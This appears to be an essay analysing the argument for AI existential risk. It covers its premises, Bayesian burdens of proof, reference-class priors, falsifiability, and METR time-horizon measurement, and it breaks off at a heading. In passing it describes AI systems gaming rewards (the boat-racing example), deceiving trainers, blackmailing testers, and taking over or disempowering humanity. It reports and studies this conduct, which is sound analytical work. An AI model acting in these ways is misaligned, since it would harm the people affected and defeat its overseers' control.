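# Evaluating the premises of the AI existential risk argument: continued progress, capability beyond humans, and the threat from a more capable agent

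## What does the argument say, and what does it leave unsaid?

The case for existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the argument that future AI systems could cause human extinction, or some irreversible loss on a similar scale. Computer scientists sketched it in the 1950s and 1960s, philosophers gave it most of its present vocabulary in the 2010s, and it became a matter of general public debate after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. Its shortest form has three premises and a conclusion:

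1. AI systems will keep getting more capable (the progress premise).
2. They will eventually surpass people along measurable axes of capability (the superiority premise).
3. A system far more capable than people could threaten human survival (the threat premise).
4. Therefore, AI could threaten human survival (the conclusion).

Critics call the conclusion extraordinary, while defenders reply that no single premise is. Some of this disagreement comes from the wording, because people use the same four sentences to make claims of very different strength. Someone who says that AI could threaten human survival may mean only that the idea isn't absurd, or may expect it to happen in their lifetime. The premises as written are more or less enough to support the first claim, but the second needs much more.

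Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that people should expect thinking machines to take control at some stage. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which machines that far surpass people improve themselves ever faster. Wikipedia's *Existential risk from artificial general intelligence* covers both. The philosopher Nick Bostrom added an account of the machines' motives in 2012 and 2014. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, reduce it to two theses: almost any final goal can go together with high intelligence, and many different goals give a system reason to gather resources and resist shutdown.

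### The basic terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Papers differ on what counts as a drastic loss. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) counts a risk as existential if it matters morally at least as much as extinction. *AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, uses outcomes instead. It counts three as humanity failing to survive: extinction; near-extinction, where the population stays drastically reduced for thousands of years; and a loss of autonomy, where AI systems dominate so thoroughly that people can no longer make meaningful choices. It does not count a loss of control in which AI systems hold political power but leave people a good deal of freedom in their personal lives.

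Disempowerment is a broader term, meaning people's permanent loss of control over their future, with or without deaths. It therefore includes the mild machine government that Cappelen and colleagues leave out. Two people could agree on every detail of such a future and still disagree about whether it was an existential catastrophe. The choice of definition also affects any estimate of the risk, since a stricter definition makes doom less probable.

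Capability is what a system can do, and a measurable axis is an ability that testers can score for both people and machines, such as proving theorems or finishing software tasks. Capability is a more piecemeal notion than intelligence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants the development of smarter-than-human AI halted, based its older statement of the case, *Four Background Claims* (2015), on the idea that people have one very general ability to solve problems and achieve goals across many domains. Bales and colleagues think the argument requires only systems that are very good at the various tasks useful for gaining power, not unified general intelligence, consciousness or humanlike desires. They suggest "supercapability" as a better label than superintelligence. The usual term is still superintelligence, which means a system that far exceeds the best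 people at nearly every cognitive task, and that is much more than the superiority premise requires.

An agent is a system that chooses actions over time in pursuit of an outcome. The standard example is Stockfish, the leading chess program, which MIRI's *The Problem* uses to distinguish agency from feeling. Stockfish has no desires in any human sense, but if an opponent blocks one of its plans, it finds another, and nothing the opponent does will get it to go easy. Misalignment is a mismatch between what a system pursues and what its makers or users want. Bales and colleagues give a small real example. Developers wanted an AI system to win a boat-racing video game but rewarded it for scoring points, so it learned to steer in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race.

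### From "could" to "probably will"

The three premises alone don't quite yield even the modest conclusion. One reason is that steady progress does not guarantee superiority. A system that halved its gap to the human level each year, scoring 50% of that level, then 75%, then 87.5%, would keep improving but never reach it. The premise that AI will surpass humans therefore needs its own evidence.

There is also a gap between the superiority premise, which is about surpassing people along measurable axes, and the threat premise, which is about a system *far more capable than people*. Stockfish is far better than any human at chess, but it doesn't endanger anyone. Connecting the two premises requires a further claim that machines will surpass people on enough axes, by a wide enough margin, and on the axes that matter in a conflict. Bales and colleagues give the examples of misinformation campaigns,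 new military technology and stock market profits.

Once that link is in place the modest conclusion follows easily, mostly because it asks for so little. A threat is already only a possibility of harm, so "could threaten" hedges twice. Compare the claim that AI will probably destroy us. To get there from the same premises, one needs all of the following as well:

- People actually build and deploy systems this capable.
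- The systems act as agents.
- Their goals conflict with human interests.
- Nobody stops them in time.

The word "will" in the progress and superiority premises makes it easy to overlook that someone has to build these systems. If "will" is a forecast, the premises already assume that someone does. If it only describes where the technology leads when nobody interferes, a lasting worldwide ban would keep humanity safe while leaving both premises essentially true. Bales and colleagues offer several reasons why someone might deploy such a dangerous system: some people won't take the danger seriously, companies and governments compete, and a system may appear safe throughout development and become dangerous only after release.

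Whether advanced AI will be an agent is also open to dispute. Bales and colleagues cite Eric Drexler, who argues that developers can and should build advanced AI without goals in the relevant sense. Others expect goals to emerge in training even if nobody intends them, because pursuing goals is an effective way to get complicated things done. Even a vastly capable agent can have goals that conflict little with people's interests. Whether humans could stop a hostile system depends partly on whether they notice it in time, and partly on whether they have already given it control. Militaries, for example, might put drones under AI command because it works well.

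These extra steps describe the standard route to disaster, in which a misaligned system turns on its makers. Other routes skip some of them. Cappelen and colleagues count a terrorist group with a sufficiently powerful and perfectly obedient AI as one way for AI to destroy humanity, and this route needs no misaligned agent. They also discuss what the literature calls supernumerosity, in which millions of AI systems, each only about as capable as a person, run large parts of the economy and of the world's weapons. That scenario barely relies on the superiority premise. A critic who refutes one step of the standard route has therefore answered the best-known version of the worry but must still address these others.

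### Weak and strong forms

People who accept the same premise can mean very different things by it. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) describes a "superintelligence perspective" that is common among people who work on AI and AI safety. Its proponents expect that AI systems will automate most AI research within a few years, that the resulting feedback loop will quickly produce systems far beyond the most capable humans at virtually every cognitive task, and that those systems will transform the world very soon afterwards, perhaps with a century of technological progress in a decade. Williams observes that each of these claims combines a view about the direction of AI with a view about its speed and scale, so one can accept the direction while doubting how fast or how far AI will go.

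Williams writes about superintelligence and its effects in general, and human survival is a separate question. His distinction applies almost unchanged to the premises about continued progress and capability beyond humans. For the threat premise, the natural distinction is between claiming that a more capable agent might be a threat and claiming that it very probably would be.

| Premise | Weak form | Strong form |
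|---|---|---|
| Progress | AI systems will go on getting more capable, at whatever pace. | Progress will be very fast, because within a few years AI will do most of the work of improving AI. |
| Superiority | AI systems will surpass the best people on a growing number of measurable axes. | AI systems will soon surpass the best people by a wide margin at virtually every cognitive task. |
| Threat | A system far more capable than people could end or permanently disempower humanity. | Such a system, built with anything like present methods, probably would. |

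The strong threat premise differs in kind from the other premises because it already assumes that the system is an agent, that its goals conflict with ours, and that we fail to stop it. Anyone who asserts it must argue for each of these. The most common mistake in arguments on the subject is to defend the weak forms of the premises, which are hard to deny, and then draw the strong conclusion. Critics also make a mistake when they show that progress will be slower or less even than enthusiasts expect and treat the matter as closed. Williams, who is broadly sympathetic to the sceptics, concedes that their best arguments address only speed and scale, and adds that none of them is decisive.

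Some readers of MIRI's essay *The Problem* think speed matters to the strong forms of the argument, even though extinction in 2090 is still extinction. One critic on the forum LessWrong objected that the essay tacitly assumes a very quick jump from roughly human-level systems to vastly superhuman ones. If several years separated the two, the dangerous systems would arrive in a world that had long had machines able to do software engineering, computer security and AI research, and people could use those machines to work on safety. The critic thought a three-year window would cut the chance of an AI takeover to about a third, and that an argument that leaves out such years is missing steps.

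A defender answered with an analogy to raising a dragon. However slowly the dragon grows, there is a first day on which it is strong enough to burn down the city, and its keepers learned everything they know about it when it was small. The critic replied that this is too abstract to show much, since many things do carry over from one setting to another, as when a machine built in America works in Australia, which it usually does. They disagree about whether lessons from systems too weak to take over will hold for systems that are strong enough. Slower progress gives people more lessons without guaranteeing that they are the right ones. The weak progress premise therefore doesn't remove the danger, but it does make the danger harder to estimate.

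### Other ways of stating the case

Cappelen and colleagues use only two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Two are enough partly because they define "extremely powerful" as having the kind of capabilities needed to threaten humanity's survival. The first premise therefore covers progress, the *ability* to destroy us, and whatever superiority that ability requires. The second covers agency, conflict and the failure to stop the machines.

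Cappelen and colleagues then examine the ways the argument could fail. In a "technical plateau", the science proves too hard. In a "cultural plateau", humanity bans the research. In the "alignment" scenario, powerful systems exist but their goals keep them from destroying humanity. In the "oversight" scenario, people reliably detect and disable the systems that would. Any one of these is enough for survival, so doom requires all four to fail. The logic is the same as in the usual chain of premises, since denying any necessary premise gives a survival story. But this framing shifts the burden of explanation onto the sceptic, as Cappelen and colleagues openly intend. In a published reply, Rory Svarc argues that they fail to substantiate their claim that extremely powerful AI would enter into destructive conflict with humanity.

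MIRI is more explicit about the middle of the argument. *The Problem*, which the institute put on its own site in February 2025 and on LessWrong that August, makes four claims about the danger:

1. AI capabilities have no ceiling at the human level.
2. Superintelligent AI is very likely to behave in a goal-oriented way.
3. It is very likely to pursue the wrong goals.
4. Building it with the wrong goals would be lethally dangerous.

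A fifth claim, about policy, is that a sufficiently aggressive response can still avert catastrophe. MIRI's version gives agency and misalignment, which the three-premise version leaves out, a numbered claim each. Instead of asking whether people will build such systems, MIRI demands that they don't. It also makes strong claims at nearly every step. It expects human-level generality to lead quickly to superintelligence, would be moderately surprised if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away, and regards extinction as the default outcome. A reader can accept the claim about ceilings, which is close to the weak superiority premise, and reject any of the later claims.

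Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, outlines the position she means to criticise. Her outline opens with "if superhuman AI systems are built", so it assumes continued progress and capability beyond humans, and the rest of the argument is about goals. Bales and colleagues ask why AI systems might seek power, why they might get it, why that might lead to catastrophe, and why people would deploy them anyway. They advise readers to treat the arguments as aiming for plausibility, well short of proof or very high probability. That is considerably more modest than MIRI's position, though much of the reasoning is the same.

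A more modest version of the argument, from effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out where effort and money do the most good), drops most of the forecasting. Its first premise is that superintelligence is only a matter of time, and nobody can be confident that it is more than a decade away. Reasonable uncertainty therefore allows at least a 1% chance that it arrives within five years. The second premise is that nobody can be confident humanity would survive for long afterward, and even without a sudden jump in capabilities, people might gradually lose control of events. The conclusion is that AI risk warrants urgent investigation and precautions, because nobody should neglect a credible near-term risk of that kind.

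To reach this conclusion about what to do, the argument adds a principle of caution that the three-premise version lacks. Some opponents put the chance of superintelligence in any given decade far below 1%. An opponent can also accept the 1% figure and still reject the conclusion, on the grounds that plenty of people already work on the problem, or that nobody can usefully study the safety of a technology that doesn't exist yet.

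The philosopher David Chalmers once asked whether there was a canonical source, with explicit premises and a conclusion, for the argument that artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the range of human abilities) would bring ruin. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* answers that people who expect ruin mostly came to that view by adjusting their probabilities in response to many separate lines of evidence, rather than through a crisp deduction. If so, a numbered argument is mainly useful for finding where two people disagree. Refuting a premise may also leave a believer's confidence largely intact, which a sceptic could fairly hold against the whole position.

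### The current public dispute

The best-known recent argument about AI existential risk is between Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander. Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, expressed scepticism about AI doom in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, co-wrote "AI 2027", an April 2025 scenario with one ending in which a superintelligent AI exterminates humanity. On September 20, 2026, annoyed by some of Pinker's social-media posts, Alexander challenged him on X to a public debate with money at stake.

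Pinker (2026) declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, published in the magazine *Quillette*. He called competitive debates a spectator sport and set out his objections in writing instead. Alexander (2026) answered those objections one at a time on October 6 in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. Pinker (2026) replied at much greater length on November 23 in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, again in *Quillette*. Williams had published his essay the day before, and he lists Pinker among the "responsible sceptics", his term for people who accept that AI capabilities are advancing rapidly but doubt the superintelligence perspective.

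## What makes a claim extraordinary, and who has to prove it?

Pinker opens his November essay, under the heading "Really? Really?", with the last days of humanity as "AI 2027" describes them. In that scenario, an AI silently infects almost everyone with biological weapons, sets them off with a chemical spray, and sends drones after the survivors. He then notes that Alexander has put the chance of extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three. Many people share Pinker's disbelief, and they usually defend it with the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence.

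### From miracles to odds

The maxim goes back to arguments about miracles. The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in 1748 that people know the laws of nature from uniform experience, so anyone who hears of a miracle has to weigh the witness's word against all of that experience. Hume would believe the witness only if false testimony would be an even greater miracle. Early in the nineteenth century, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace put the point in terms of probability, using the example of drawing the only black ball from an urn of a million. The sociologist Marcello Truzzi asked for "extraordinary proof" in 1975, and the astronomer Carl Sagan made the present wording famous in his 1979 book *Broca's Brain*, while discussing claims such as levitation and alien visitors. Deming (2016) traces this history in *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?* and complains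 that Sagan never defined "extraordinary", which let people use the word against any idea they found unorthodox.

Probability theory can supply a definition. The prior is the probability someone gives a claim before considering the specific evidence for it. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes's theorem connects them:

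posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The posterior odds are the odds after taking the evidence into account. Suppose a disease affects one person in 1,000, so the prior odds are 1 to 999, and a test detects every case but also flags one healthy person in 1,000. The likelihood ratio of a positive result is 1,000, so the posterior odds are 1,000 to 999, or a probability of about 50%. Counting people gives the same answer, since in a population of a million, 1,000 sick people and 999 healthy ones would test positive. For a patient who already had an even chance of being ill, the same result would raise the probability to 99.9%. With a weaker test, whose likelihood ratio is 20, a positive result would give someone with the original one-in-1,000 risk only about a 2% chance of being ill.

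Extraordinary evidence, then, is evidence that would be very unlikely to turn up if the claim were false. It need not look impressive. A newspaper's report of the winning lottery numbers is enough to establish an event with a prior probability of one in many millions, because a careless printer would almost never print exactly those numbers by mistake. By contrast, if a witness who gets a ball's colour wrong once in a thousand times says that the black ball came out of Laplace's urn, the chance that it did is still only about one in a thousand, because the witness would mistake a white ball for black far more often than the black ball would be drawn.

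Likelihood ratios also multiply when the pieces of evidence are independent. Three pieces with a ratio of 10 each are as strong as one with a ratio of 1,000, so a case can be strong without any single dramatic finding. Three experts who all got their opinion from the same book aren't independent, and they count for little more than one. Deming prefers to count observations. He argues that if people have seen lead fall a million times, it takes a million and one sightings of floating lead to establish that lead can float. This seems wrong to me, since a few well-controlled demonstrations that nobody can explain away would be enough.

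### Three meanings of one word

A claim can be extraordinary because it is improbable given what people already know, because nothing like it has happened before, or because its consequences would be enormous. Human extinction by AI can seem extraordinary in all three ways, which makes them easy to confuse. Only improbability raises the amount of evidence needed, because it is the only one of the three that appears in the formula, where the prior odds measure it.

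A claim's novelty matters only as a clue to how probable it is. Before the first aeroplane, everyone had seen countless heavy objects fall, but Deming points out that stones have no engines or wings, so their falling was poor evidence against a flying machine. Deming also holds that a claim is extraordinary only when there is massive evidence for its exact opposite, so changing a single condition cancels the old evidence. This standard is too lenient, because a long record of failed perpetual-motion machines counts against the next one even if it has a new kind of flywheel. Lack of precedent is informative when something has had many chances to happen and hasn't. Nobody has yet built a system far more capable than people, so the fact that no such system has killed anyone is very weak evidence that one would be safe.

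A claim doesn't need stronger evidence merely because its consequences would be larger. Large asteroids hit the Earth less often than small ones, so the prior for a large impact should be lower. But once astronomers have measured an asteroid's orbit, they don't need better measurements to predict a collision just because it would do more damage.

Consequences also affect what people should do. *Prove it! The Burden of Proof Game in Science vs. Pseudoscience Disputes* (Pigliucci and Boudry, 2013) distinguishes an evidential burden of proof, which depends on how plausible the claims are, from a prudential one, which also depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. A smoke detector should err towards false alarms, and a criminal court should err towards acquittal. If a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L, it is worth taking whenever the probability of the loss exceeds C/L.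 For human extinction that threshold may be very low. Still, precautions against AI can be expensive, and Pigliucci and Boudry warn that people who ignore prior probabilities can use the precautionary principle to paralyse policy.

### Who applies the maxim to AI?

Some critics, of whom the investor Marc Andreessen is one of the best known, think the prior is close to zero. Andreessen (2023), in *AI Will Save the World*, argues that people own and control AI like any other technology, and dismisses the idea of software that will "spring to life" and murder everyone as something from the movies. AIwire's *‘AI Will Save the World’ Says Marc Andreessen* (2023) quotes his main reason, which is that the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity is "a profound category error", because AI is not a living being with billions of years of evolution behind it. This is a good reason to doubt that AI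 will have an animal's instinct to fight, but the standard argument doesn't depend on that instinct. It requires only that a system pursues some goal, as Stockfish does, and that people are in the way of that goal.

David Shapiro, a former member of the AI safety movement, applies Sagan's maxim in his reply to "AI 2027", *Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence* (2025). He argues that "AI will probably kill everyone" is an extraordinary claim with hardly any evidence behind it. His target is the strong conclusion that this outcome is probable. He reports that in his own experiments he could easily give models whatever values he wanted, and he regards the published cases of misbehaviour as products of artificial test conditions. He also objects that nobody can predict the character of a technology that doesn't exist yet. If so, experiments on 2025 models can't show that far more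 capable systems will be easy to align, either.

Williams makes the most careful use of the maxim, under the name "default scepticism". Crazy things rarely happen, and on the superintelligence perspective, the largest and fastest transformation in human history will happen within a few years. The size and novelty of this change are legitimate evidence against the prediction, because very few periods of a few years have contained a transformation on anything like that scale. This gives a low prior for the strong forms of the progress and superiority premises but doesn't affect the weak forms. Even so, Williams thinks the chance that the sceptics are wrong should weigh heavily on collective decisions.

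On the other side, blake8086 (2023), in *Ordinary claims require ordinary evidence*, a post on LessWrong, denies that AI risk is an extraordinary claim in the first place. The post derives it from five "axioms":

1. AI gets better and never worse.
2. Intelligence always helps.
3. No one knows how to align AI.
4. Resources are finite.
5. A more intelligent AI can't be stopped.

According to blake8086, optimists picture a particular scenario, such as *The Terminator*, and find it improbable, but things could go wrong in a vast number of ways. That is a fair answer to part of Pinker's incredulity. The chemical spray and the drones make the ending of "AI 2027" vivid, but each added detail makes that ending less probable. Alexander's estimate of one in five to one in three covers every way AI might cause extinction, not just that one.

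The axioms are weaker. A commenter called Odd anon pointed out that "gets better, never worse" doesn't mean that AI will improve forever or soon surpass people, and that many people reject the claim that no one can align AI. Another, TAG, argued that a commercially useful system has to respond to its users' wishes, so existing products are aligned well enough. TAG thought that anyone who replies that "well enough" won't do for a superintelligence must assume a sudden jump in capability. A critic found the same assumption in MIRI's essay, but it is not among the five axioms.

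Jiro made the best objection, which is that every rational believer thinks the conclusion follows naturally from the evidence, so if that were enough to make a claim ordinary, nobody would ever make an extraordinary one. In Bayesian terms, blake8086 has tried to use the probability reached at the end of the argument as the prior. A derivation can still show that a low prior was a mistake, but only if people find the premises probable before they notice what they imply. Even then, a conclusion that depends on several probable premises can be much less probable than any of them. Odd anon suggested that the optimists hold the strange view, since the average person already thinks AI is dangerous. Popularity might decide who has to speak first in a debate, but it is weak evidence about what superintelligent machines would do.

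### Which past cases set the prior?

A common way to choose a prior is to compare the new case with a set of past cases, called a reference class, and see how often the event happened in them. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) does this for several reference classes and describes the exercise as rough. The table gives the results for a fifty-year period.

| Past cases | Quantity estimated | Range | Weighted average |
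|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a much more capable species | Share of other species that die out | 0–67% | 6.69% |
| Threatening inventions | Chance that one causes human extinction | 0.61–6.33% | 3.94% |
| AI systems to date | Chance that one kills 8 billion people | 0–0.104% | 0.0718% |
| Other alleged threats, such as asteroids and bioweapons | Chance of human extinction | 0–0.056% | 0.00539% |

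The prior for human extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how one combines the classes. Freitas-Groff concludes that the risk is too large to dismiss as a far-fetched wager, but that most of the classes don't support a probability of doom above one half.

The choice of prior greatly affects how strong the evidence must be to satisfy the maxim. Raising a prior of 1 in 10,000 to Alexander's one in five takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 2,500, and raising it to one in three takes about 5,000. From a prior of 1 in 6, ratios of 1.25 and 2.5 are enough. The comparison is rough because Alexander's figures have no deadline. Two people can therefore agree on the strength of the evidence but disagree about whether it is nearly sufficient or far too weak.

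The risk estimates for inventions also depend on how historians count past inventions. No invention has wiped out humanity, but a short list of harmless ones doesn't show that the next is perfectly safe. Freitas-Groff therefore starts with a standard assumption, a Beta distribution with both parameters set to 0.5. After *n* inventions without a catastrophe, the estimated chance that the next one causes a catastrophe is 0.5/(*n* + 1). Seven harmless inventions give 6.25% and eighty give about 0.6%, close to the two ends of the range in the table. A historian who groups inventions into a few broad categories will therefore get a risk several times higher than one who lists the same inventions individually.

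Sceptics often prefer the class of failed doomsday predictions. *The AI Apocalypse is Extremely Boring Now* (Robbins, 2026) begins with Wulfstan, the Archbishop of York, who preached in 1014, during the Viking invasions, that the world was nearing its end. A thousand failed prophecies would bring the same formula down to 0.05%. This class has two problems. Nobody would be around to record a successful prediction of human extinction, so survivors will always find that every such prediction failed, however dangerous their past was. And Wulfstan would presumably have preached the same sermon whether or not the end was near, so the sermon has a likelihood ratio of about one. The long history of such sermons is a good reason to give no weight to the bare fact that someone predicts doom, but it is much weaker evidence about a prediction that comes with a mechanism people can examine.

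People who believe the AI risk argument prefer to compare AI to a new species. Alexander's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023) sets this comparison beside the one with past inventions. About a hundred major inventions since the beginning of agriculture have failed to kill humanity, which gives a base rate of about 0%. About a dozen times, a more intelligent species has succeeded its predecessor and wiped it out, which gives a base rate of about 100%. The second count is loose, since *Homo habilis* didn't build *Homo erectus* as humans would build AI, and an ancestor that gradually turns into its descendant hasn't been exterminated. But Alexander is mocking this exercise, which people on LessWrong call "reference class tennis", and insisting that choosing one base rate over another takes an argument.

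Freitas-Groff acknowledges this objection but thinks it is weaker than it seems, because some reference classes are more plausible than others and the exercise at least shows which comparison a person has to rely on to reach a high or low number. The exercise also produced a result that is often overlooked in arguments about doomsday. The priors for how much of humanity's present resources advanced AI would come to control run from 5% to 60%, far above the priors for extinction. A claim that AI will take over much of the world therefore needs considerably less evidence than a claim that it will kill everyone, though control over resources isn't the same as permanent disempowerment.

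### Who has to prove what?

Pigliucci and Boudry argue that the burden of proof falls on the side whose claim has the lower prior probability, and that the consensus of relevant experts should set that prior where one exists. They are sceptics who wrote mainly about UFOs and the paranormal, but they reject the rule that the burden falls on whoever makes the positive claim, which would put it on those who say AI will destroy us. Their objection is that anyone can turn a positive claim into a negative one by rewording it. "AI will destroy humanity" denies that humanity will survive AI, and "humanity will survive" is also a claim about the future.

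That works well for UFOs, because astronomers largely agree, but it doesn't settle much for AI. Alexander cites a survey in which the median AI researcher seems to put the risk at 5–10%, but researchers formed those opinions after hearing the arguments, so using them as a prior for the same arguments would count the arguments twice. It is also unclear who the relevant experts are, since knowing how to build today's systems is a different skill from forecasting what much stronger ones will do. The survey does suggest that someone who is 99.9% sure of survival needs a reason for that confidence. One way to ask for that reason is to ask which of Cappelen and colleagues' four survival stories the optimist expects to come true.

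Pigliucci and Boudry also describe local burdens of proof, which shift back and forth as each side makes particular claims within the dispute. These are more useful here than a single burden for the whole question. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used a group of language models to extract 1,943 conclusions, and the reasoning behind them, from interviews on the *Lex Fridman Podcast*. In 76% of cases, the reasoning relied on at least one unstated premise. On existential risk, the opposing sides disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts, and seldom about present facts.

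The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy agree about what AI can do today but disagree about how fast capability will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun expects countermeasures to keep pace with attacks. For example, he expects everyone to have a personal AI assistant that filters out manipulation by other AIs. Yampolskiy thinks permanent control would require the most complex software ever written to run for a century without a bug. Both need to support their predictions, even though LeCun's is optimistic. Koçak and colleagues also found that pessimistic conclusions came with slightly more premises than optimistic ones, 5.85 against 5.47 on average, and they suggest that pessimists may have felt compelled to argue at greater length.

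### Is the argument unfalsifiable?

A more serious charge is that believers have framed their argument so that no evidence could count against it. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes this charge against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that present training methods produce systems with alien preferences, and that these systems will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them once they are powerful enough. Barnett and colleagues ask only that the theory make some testable prediction about weaker systems, not that anyone produce a hostile superintelligence, and they find no such prediction. They point out that millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that friendly behaviour shows little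 about a system trained to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a colleague who brings in homemade cookies is plotting to poison the office.

The cookie comparison is weaker than it looks. People trust the colleague because they have long experience of human beings and know roughly what motivates them, and they have no comparable experience with machines far more capable than people. But the charge has some merit, since Yudkowsky and Soares do cite evidence from current models, including blackmail by Claude Opus 4 and a period in which the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Anyone who counts misbehaviour as evidence for the theory must also count good behaviour as evidence against it. Suppose that testers would have a 90% chance of finding such misbehaviour if the theory is true and a 60% chance if it is false. Finding it would multiply the odds that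 the theory is true by 1.5, and not finding it would multiply them by 10%/40%, or 0.25.

Barnett and colleagues add that these misdeeds are distinctly human, so they support a theory of human drives better than one of alien drives. This is a reasonable criticism of the book, but it offers little reassurance. One reader replied that a single superintelligent human with selfish preferences could be a disaster too.

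Another reader argued that a system that can't yet deceive its trainers convincingly has no reason to try, so the worst behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable. The reader added that when researchers do produce such behaviour in a laboratory, critics dismiss the experiment as artificial. Pigliucci and Boudry argue that absence of evidence counts against a claim to the extent that the claim leads one to expect the evidence. The lack of physical traces is damaging to the claim that alien spacecraft keep landing, but biologists expect gaps in the fossil record because fossils rarely form. If dangerous deception requires abilities that current models lack, its absence today is also to be expected and is little evidence against the risk.

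This defence makes today's good behaviour nearly worthless as evidence against the theory, but today's models then provide almost no evidence for it either, so the theory has to rest on its general reasoning about goals and training. Barnett and colleagues argue that developers made language models more controllable from GPT-1 to GPT-5 by releasing them, observing problems and fixing them, and they expect this to continue. Their evidence is similarly limited because, as with the young dragon, nobody has yet tested whether the lessons hold once the system can resist correction.

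The coming years will provide some evidence about AI risk, but the same uneventful year can rationally make one person less worried and another more worried. A comment on *Predictable updating about AI risk* gives two examples. Someone who expects a 1% chance of doom each year until 2050, and none afterwards, should become a little less worried with every year that humanity survives. Someone who thinks that AI may stall below the human level, but that doom is certain if it doesn't, should become more worried with every year that it fails to stall. A forecast is falsifiable in a useful sense only if the forecaster says in advance which observations would lower the estimate.

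### Uncertainty is not safety

When the evidence is this thin, uncertainty is no reason to assume that AI will be safe. The economist Tyler Cowen argued in 2023 that no one can foresee the results of a radical technological change, just as no one foresaw those of the printing press, and that existential risk from AI is one distant possibility among many. Alexander calls it the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy to reason that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. He imagines astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. Nobody would be comforted by not knowing what it was going to do. Listing a hundred things the aliens might want and giving each a 1% chance wouldn't show that the danger was small, because the items aren't equally probable and the length of the list is arbitrary.

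Alexander also gives a real example from early in the coronavirus pandemic, when some doctors said there was no evidence that the virus could spread between people. They meant that nobody had studied the question yet, but they treated "it doesn't spread" as the assumption that needed no support, and used it to argue against precautions.

Alexander's own rule for total uncertainty, a probability of 50%, is not much better, because it depends on the wording of the question in the same way as the list of aliens' motives does. Someone with no information could give 50% to "AI will kill everyone", 50% to "AI will enslave everyone" and 50% to "AI will make everyone immortal", and these can't all be right. Uncertainty is no evidence of safety, but Cowen also has a better point, which Alexander largely passes over. Destruction is easier to imagine than the many small adjustments by which a society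 copes, so people who think about the future tend to come up with more stories of ruin than of coping, whether or not ruin is likely. The number of doom scenarios in circulation is therefore poor evidence of danger.

In Stockholm in 2026, the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi made a related argument. She called the claim that AI is likely to become smarter than people by 2030 "completely baseless", on the grounds that nobody can specify the operations by which a machine would build a machine smarter than us. Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, replies that by this standard nobody could forecast a new technology without already knowing how to build it. Yet engineers predicted faster computer chips for decades before they had the designs. Hattiangadi's argument is fair against anyone who claims to know the date, but it doesn't support the opposite forecast,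 that machines won't surpass people by 2030, which would need its own evidence.

In 1945, someone asked the builders of the atomic bomb a question of this kind: whether the first test might set the atmosphere on fire. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the text of a talk sceptical of AI doom, recounts that physicists at Los Alamos did the analysis and found a satisfactory margin of safety. They did this without waiting for anyone to prove that the air would burn. They could be confident because the laws of nuclear reactions were fairly well understood, but the developers of superintelligence have no such laws to calculate with.

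## Will AI systems keep getting more capable?

Most of the case for continued progress in AI rests on extending a trend, as engineers did when they predicted faster chips before they had the designs. The trend people cite most is growth in the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long the work takes a skilled human. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025.

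### How METR measures a time horizon

The procedure, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes, starts from a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained, and a program can check whether an attempt succeeded. METR then takes four steps:

1. Skilled people attempt the tasks. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, asks them to work as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable timings, it uses an estimate.
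2. The AI model attempts the same tasks, six times each, with software that lets it use tools. Reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated, and rescore them.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, which gives the probability of success for a task of any human length.
4. It finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

One way to write the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time the task takes people, and METR chooses h and b to fit the model's successes and failures. When t equals h the formula gives one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. A larger b means that success falls off faster as tasks get longer.

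OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the original tasks. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a LessWrong thread, gives its 80% horizon as 25 minutes. These two points put b at about 0.8, so the curve predicts that GPT-5 would succeed on 36% of tasks twice as long as its 50% horizon and 13% of tasks ten times as long. Predicted success therefore falls gradually as tasks get longer. The 50% is an average across tasks, and success on individual tasks varies widely. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

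The horizon measures how difficult a task is by how long it takes people, though it is often mistaken for the time an AI can work on its own. AI models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The people METR timed also had no prior knowledge of the project, so a two-hour task would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

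### The results up to November 2026

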